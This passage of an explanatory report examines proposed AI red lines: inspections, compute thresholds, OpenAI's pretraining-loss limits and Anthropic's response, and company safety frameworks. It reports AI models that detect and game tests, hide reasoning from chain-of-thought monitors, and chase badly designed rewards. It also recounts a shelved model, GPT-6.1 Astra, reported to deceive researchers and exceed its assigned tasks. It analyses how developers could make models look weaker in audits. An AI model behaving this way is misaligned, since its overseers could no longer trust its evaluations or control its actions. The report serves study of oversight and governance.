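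Inspectors would also need time to build a good scaffold. The institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, and the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could reach a 25% success rate using only about 13% as much text as with the ordinary one. An inspector with one day and a standard scaffold could easily underestimate a model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so their results may not reflect how they would perform outside a test.

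Finding the model may be the hardest part. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. It thought this would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. But Futurism reports that it warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company pointed out that earlier verification systems took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

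In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that on-site inspectors test the safety of their systems. Brakel (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, called this an excellent first step in *We must pressure AI companies*. He also wants binding oversight, and he warned governments not to shield the companies from lawsuits in return.

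Unlike outsiders, inspectors inside a company could test models before release, use versions that don't refuse, and compare the company's list of models with its records of computing power. If inspectors found a large training run that didn't match any model on the list, they could ask what it had produced. This would make it much harder for a company to hide a model at a site that inspectors visit.

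Inspection would not help at a site that inspectors don't know about, and a company can move a model to another building by copying a file. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology for checking how chips are used, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States. Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors chosen by an American company or the American government.

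Imperfect inspections can still be useful. Suppose inspectors had access to half of a company's models and their tests brought out a forbidden ability half the time. They would catch a quarter of breaches, just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example, where each side had to catch at least one in four. Better access or better tests would raise that figure, but neither helps if the other is completely missing.

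### Which line is sharper and easier to check

Once governments have agreed on a test, the replication line is clearer than the weapons-uplift line. At the end of a run, a working copy either exists or doesn't, and two inspectors who watch the same run should agree on which. Somebody still has to choose the test's mock network, budget, time limit and pass mark. Testing for weapons uplift requires similar choices about the task and the participants, and the result is a ratio with a wide margin of error.

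Replication is also easier to check. Inspectors can run an automated test on isolated computers, and each run takes hours. With enough machines, they could take just a few days to do the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% success rate. An uplift trial that could reliably detect a doubling from 5% to 10% would need about 870 people. If it resembled the one by Hong and colleagues, it would also take eight weeks in a laboratory, and the company might have a newer model by then.

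For weapons uplift, inspectors would probably have to rely on a substitute, such as a set of biology problems that a model can answer in an afternoon. Such a test would be easy to repeat, but Zhang and colleagues found large gains on such problems at a time when Hong and colleagues found little or no gain in the laboratory. A limit based on the problems would therefore have stopped models that were not yet much use to a novice in the laboratory. A cautious government might accept that as a safety margin and run a large laboratory trial every year or so to see whether the gap was closing.

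The replication line has a different problem, since its easiest versions came too late. Anyone can already download models that can copy themselves onto a machine they have access to, and some that can first break into a poorly defended one. For the line to prevent something, a government would have to set it at a harder test, such as surviving on a network where defenders are actively removing copies.

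## Limits set as numbers: training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is much easier to determine than a model's ability to replicate itself or give weapons uplift, because a developer has to reserve the chips before a training run starts. Lawmakers have therefore used compute to decide which models deserve attention. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using another number from training, pretraining loss, to set limits at which developers would have to stop.

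### Why lawmakers chose powers of ten

Three well-known rules use training compute:

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces serious risks, reports incidents and protects the model from theft |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
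| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework |

None of these thresholds is a ban. The European one only creates a presumption that a model has the capabilities that worry regulators, so a developer can argue that its model lacks them. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold that has them.

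For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

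Nobody had evidence that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, outsiders estimated that GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold covered the best models already on the market, while the American one covered only their successors. Powers of ten also suit training compute because it grows by multiples and outsiders can only estimate it roughly. Later lawmakers relied heavily on precedent. California and New York both put 10^26 into law after President Trump had revoked the executive order that made the number familiar.

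*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best initial filter available at the time. More compute tends to produce more capable models, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it to some extent, and a company that cuts it to avoid regulation usually ends up with a worse model. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which can't afford such large runs. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to pick out models for a closer look, and then test what those models can do. They would not use compute to decide which precautions a model needs.

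Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Falcon 180B with about a fifth as much training compute, by the formula above. Better data, extra training at the end and more computing time per answer can all improve a model without a larger initial run. Hooker would prefer a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

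The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler also think compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. Covering a harmless model by mistake does limited harm under these laws, because its developer faces testing and reporting duties rather than a ban.

### Leading models below 10^26

Hooker's objection became much stronger in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25 since June.

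The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But a developer must publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold, and the law would not apply at all to a new company that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

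Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes the low totals to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if nothing restricted its research. Companies also need compute for experiments, generating training data and serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A cap on a company's total compute might therefore restrain it even where a cap on its largest run would not.

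Smaller runs are also easier to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 chips would take three months to perform 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that with this year's new methods, the same result takes about a third as much compute, which would reduce the number of chips to about 11,000. backslashN worries about plans for international agreements in which governments monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If a smaller cluster is enough, governments have many more clusters to monitor.

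### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

A measure of how well training worked, rather than how much compute it used, would reflect improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that AI developers mostly harness abilities that come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. He wants to track progress by how well models predict it.

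The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

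loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, and a loss of 0.70 means 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

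The text has to be new to the model, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it too well. OpenAI uses part of its own private code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, the staff consider this code their best test and know it isn't on the internet.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this test of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Losses then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from a drop with the unusually large GPT-4.5. They began to fall quickly in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

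Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, and the main ways of auditing their behaviour to get worse. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

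He did not name a cutoff, and the 0.68–0.70 window is only a forecast of when new abilities will appear. Manheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that when critics raised technical problems, OpenAI staff quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal.

If the limit goes near that window, developers have little time to agree on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. From 0.732 in November, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster pace, and 0.68 in four. At the older pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half. However, the recent trend rests on only a few models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure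 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI has little held-out code to test on, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and tied it to the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House Accord. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own post calling for "evolving limits". The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier or government overseer.

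Pachocki's version is a threshold at which developers must stop until a condition is met, and he expects a series of further limits after it, so it is an evolving limit rather than a fixed red line. Its advantage over a permanent line is that developers would know in advance what kind of progress would let them continue. But the condition needs a cutoff too. Someone would have to decide how much misconduct the new monitors must catch, such as whether 95% is enough.

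### What a cap at 0.90 would have stopped

Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures:

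| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

If companies had agreed never to train a model with a loss below 0.90, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 (0.876) and allowed o3 (0.902), although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

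The index is an imperfect measure. Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation that designed the original index. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Neither problem is likely to explain a 22-point rise between models from the same company.

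A supporter of Pachocki's limit could answer that the comparison should include what developers might build later. A cap at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and every reasoning model that OpenAI could have made from it. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as helping the model use that knowledge. On this view, a cap on pretraining limits how much reinforcement learning can eventually improve a model.

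OpenAI's history suggests that this could take a long time. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of the company's progress in between came after pretraining. A cap just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

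The relationship has been unstable in the other direction too. 机器之心 reports that METR, which employs Cotra and Denain, found that the index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did. Anyone who watched only the loss would have overestimated how much models' abilities had changed.

Loss can also mislead because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a less accurate model gets a better score. For example, suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 90% once and 30% once, and the second time ranks a wrong token higher. It guesses correctly half the time and has a loss of 0.65. Another model gives the right token a probability of 51% both times. It guesses correctly every time but has a higher loss, 0.67. Differences this small average out to some extent over millions of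 tokens, but small differences would decide whether some models exceeded a legal limit.

### The same prediction, two different scores

A common limit on pretraining loss also needs a common scale, which developers don't have. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Loss is an average per token, so the same total uncertainty spread over more tokens gives a lower loss.

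Suppose two models have the same total loss, 200 units, on the same passage. If one developer's software divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model's loss per token is 200/250 = 0.80. If the other's divides it into 333 tokens, its model's loss per token is 200/333 ≈ 0.60. If the limit prohibits a loss per token below 0.70, the second developer would have to stop and the first could continue, although their models predict the passage equally well.

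Testers can easily solve this problem by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage, which is the same for every model. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models score 0.20 per character.

Using different test texts is a bigger problem. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, and its published series runs from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. A limit of 0.70 applied directly to these numbers would have prohibited every model in Anthropic's series, while OpenAI's best model would still comply.

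Differences in tokenization can't plausibly explain the whole gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 3.2 times that of Fable 5.2, so to explain it, Anthropic's models would need to split the same text into more than three times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra does. Most of the difference probably comes from the code itself, since a repetitive file is easier to predict than an original one. Neither company can tell from these figures whose models predict better.

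Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The set would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it. It would also have to be fair to companies with different training data, since a model trained on a lot of code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. These are ordinary problems in test design, and solving them looks much easier than running a large trial of weapons uplift.

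### How a developer could make its loss look worse

Under a limit on pretraining loss, a developer that wanted to keep training would try to make its model look worse, which is the opposite of how people usually cheat on tests.

In a deliberately silly example, Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could train a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and its average loss would be infinite because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version could be enough. If one token in 500 contained a Z and the company raised the loss on those tokens by 20 units, the average would rise by 20/500 = 0.04, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model.

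More realistic methods are harder to recognize as sabotage. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or switching to models that don't predict one token after another. Each could raise the measured loss without making the finished model weaker. A company might also have a legitimate reason for any of these changes, so auditors would have to guess its motive.

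Kaplan's strongest point is that a company could cheat a limit on pretraining loss by letting the loss rise, with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. If regulators limited performance on useful tasks instead, a company could make its model look weaker only by selling a worse product or by misreporting its results, which auditors have a better chance of catching. This argument is less convincing for models that a company keeps in-house, because the company could hold back their abilities in a test without disappointing any customers.

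Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspicious model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. This would catch crude tricks, but the auditors would need deep access. Manheim, who is otherwise critical of the proposal, thinks pretraining loss is harder to distort than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages the result on a particular dataset.

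### If developers move to reinforcement learning

A company could also obey the limit honestly but shift its effort to later training, starting from a smaller, cheaper model and using much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that it could even slip ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, so a rule would have to define where pretraining ends.

He fears the result would be less safe. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks and earn rewards. If a reward is badly designed, intensive training teaches the model to chase the score in ways its makers didn't intend. Evidence suggests that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report on the post.

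Kaplan also compared four Claude models that had similar training after pretraining. In automated audits of bad behaviour, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

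Pachocki worries about the opposite danger. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning miss more. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has published a comparison that would settle which danger is greater. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, since a limit on pretraining alone favours whichever company is better at reinforcement learning.

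A company can avoid a compute threshold by finding better algorithms. It can't avoid SB 53's threshold by moving work to a later stage of training, because the law also counts operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would reflect better pretraining algorithms but not improvements made in the later stage. A law that limited both compute and loss would be harder to avoid than one that limited either alone, although an efficient developer with excellent reinforcement learning could still stay within both limits.

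*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in February 2025 of serious consequences for regulation if pretraining stopped driving progress, and pointed to growing evidence that this was already happening. OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 show that pretraining could still bring large improvements, but the paper's warning about rules that cover only one stage of training has held up well.

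### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Even a perfectly measured limit would create an overhang. Researchers could keep finding better training methods that their company wasn't yet allowed to use at full scale, and the company could use them all at once when the limit ended.

Suppose a limit kept OpenAI's models at a loss of 0.70 for a year while its researchers kept finding improvements that would lower the loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ended, the company could train a model with a loss of about 0.54. That drop would be larger than the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. The real overhang would probably be smaller, because researchers can confirm some ideas only in large runs. But even half as much progress would produce a drop almost three times as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's internal model.

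Someone could also steal the unused methods and train a model beyond the limit while the companies that discovered them were still waiting. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, thinks the companies probably wouldn't wait long after that. He prefers caps on companies' compute, or a delay before they use new models, and calls limits on creating capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow down.

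Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit would create an overhang, but they still support the limit. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one. A company that moves its chips from capabilities research to safety can move them back, and a company that delays using new models accumulates unused models. They argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it.

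Suppose that a one-year limit ends and the company takes another six months to return to its old trend. For those 18 months, its models are weaker than they would otherwise have been, and researchers can use the time to build better monitors. But in the last six months, the company makes 18 months of progress, three times the usual speed. The delay is worthwhile if researchers build monitors that work on the new models; otherwise, the world faces the same models with less time to react.

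A company could reduce the problem by lifting the limit in steps. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. Such research is harder to check than a finished model, because researchers can share an idea in an email and test many ideas on small models that no regulator would notice.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that the loss limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. They think that further reinforcement learning on existing models may already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the limit by building better systems. They accept this as a reason to add other limits, and expect that a first working standard would make those easier to adopt. Companies might instead agree to the loss limit, advertise it as proof of restraint and resist anything further. Larsen and colleagues think the benefits of having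 a standard at all probably outweigh that risk.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track finished models' general capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would cover most of the gaps he identifies. It would also give negotiators at least four scales on which to choose a cutoff, and a company that disliked the result on one could point to another.

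### Can a number work as a focal point if everyone measures it differently?

The compute threshold of 10^26 has worked as a focal point for American lawmakers. It was round, it had a precedent, and it meant much the same thing in California as in New York. If they now want a lower threshold, 10^25 stands out because it is the next power of ten down and the European Union already uses it. Further progress in algorithms could make that threshold outdated too.

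A loss of 0.70 is not yet a focal point, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both promise to stop there and be promising completely different things. A perplexity of exactly 2 has the same problem. It corresponds to a loss of 0.693, which is inside Pachocki's window, so it might seem an obvious limit for negotiators to agree on. But if another developer split the same text into 333 tokens instead of 250, an equally good prediction would have a loss of 0.52 and a perplexity of 1.68, and neither number stands out.

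A shared test set, scored per character, would solve this. Negotiators could then choose a round number on the new scale or the score of a well-known model. The model's score may be better, because "no better than GPT-6.2 Astra" is easier to remember and explain than a decimal.

Companies could instead promise equal improvements on their own scales, for example that none will reduce its loss by more than 5%. But the same percentage cut could use up different shares of each company's remaining room for improvement. Loss has a floor above zero, because some uncertainty about any text is unavoidable, and nobody knows where that floor is. From their November levels, a 5% cut would take OpenAI from 0.732 to 0.695 and Anthropic from 0.225 to 0.214. If the floors were 0.6 and 0.1, OpenAI would have used up 28% of that room and Anthropic only 9%.

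The simplest version that Larsen and colleagues analyse does not need a shared scale. For at least a few months, no company would train a model with a lower loss than its own best one. Each company could measure both models with the same private code, and "no further than today" is about as obvious a stopping point as there is. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their starting points. In early December, commentators were still urging Google to do the same.

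As with any freeze, the leading companies would like this version more than those still catching up would, and every company would have a reason to finish one more model before the freeze began.

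## What AI developers do when a threshold is reached

Several AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models, and some of those models have reached them. These cases are the closest thing to a field test of whether a red line changes what a developer does. The thresholds are set out in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie capabilities to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. Eight, including Anthropic's at the time, had conditions for halting development.

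### From threshold to safeguard

A company first describes an ability that would be dangerous without extra protection. Its staff test new models for that ability, and senior people decide whether a model has reached the threshold or might have. If so, the company must add stronger safeguards before it releases the model, and in some cases before it trains the model further. If the safeguards aren't ready, it is supposed to wait.

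Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers), rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

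OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability opens up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both, and then the company's leadership decides.

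Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough, before the company releases the model widely.

At all three companies, employees make the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability, and the same criticism applies to the other two. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. The board and a separate trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

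The thresholds are also less exact than they sound. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has reached one. Someone eventually has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, but the company chooses the evidence as it goes along.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not shown that the model had reached the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Anthropic (2026) describes the problem in a post on the latest rewrite of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials were too slow and too ambiguous to settle the question.

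Anthropic therefore made the decision as a precaution, though its rules already partly required that precaution. Since October 2024, its staff had needed to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else apply stronger safeguards. The effective threshold was the point at which the company lost confidence that a model was safe, which a model might reach long before it could help anyone build a weapon.

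OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, which the company defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and that it was adding the safeguards as a precaution.

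These thresholds seem to have changed what the companies did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers. It might have built them anyway to protect its reputation, but the policy gave staff a list of things to finish before launch. Neither company had to give up a product, though, and Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

A company can respond to a threshold on time and still fail to deliver the protection it promised. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to that report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

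### One Astra released, another withheld

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, its highest threshold, in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

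OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

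These problems concern what the model did, so OpenAI was applying a limit on behaviour. It has not published a cutoff that would show outsiders how far the model missed, so this was a general judgment rather than the application of a fixed line. A capability threshold may have contributed indirectly, because under the 2025 framework, as the critical post notes, only high cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

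OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than either company had given up by taking precautions in 2025. The model was reportedly much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the pace of progress doubles, as described earlier, and further acceleration seems likely, or if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

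Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, more compute and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement each year, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold (9²) improvement in one year.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had seen the unredacted report, and its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In Anthropic's example, that would be an improvement of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 at a factor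 of two. Measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish the two.

Anthropic's public position then changed within days. On 2 November it wrote in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. A week later it published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

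Acting on expectations makes sense here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models.

Anthropic was not obliged to stop when it met the threshold. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for misconduct, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and improve its own ability to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already reached the jailbreak goal in October, almost three months early.

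A model that has crossed the threshold also triggers an outside review if Anthropic has redacted important parts of a risk report that covers it. Since the company based its announcement on future models, it isn't clear whether any existing model has crossed the threshold.

### How the companies rewrote their lines

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023. Its changelog and the dated notes in Anthropic (2026) show that it has made some requirements looser and others stricter:

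| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards can't keep up | Starting point |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
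| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause; regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The research threshold refers to doubled progress, not doubled productivity of researchers | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can demand an outside review | Stricter |
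| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the higher weapons threshold | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold excludes cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser |

The biggest change was to the requirement to pause training. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also interprets the original as a promise to pause both development and deployment.

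Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

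In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a framework that made its limits depend partly on what rivals release. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new framework, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

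The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause less permissive than a right to match rivals, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

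### Why did the lines move?

Critics think companies keep their red lines only until doing so requires a sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless.

Anthropic answers that preset thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. It also argues that one careful company can't keep the world safe by pausing alone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that nobody can yet protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

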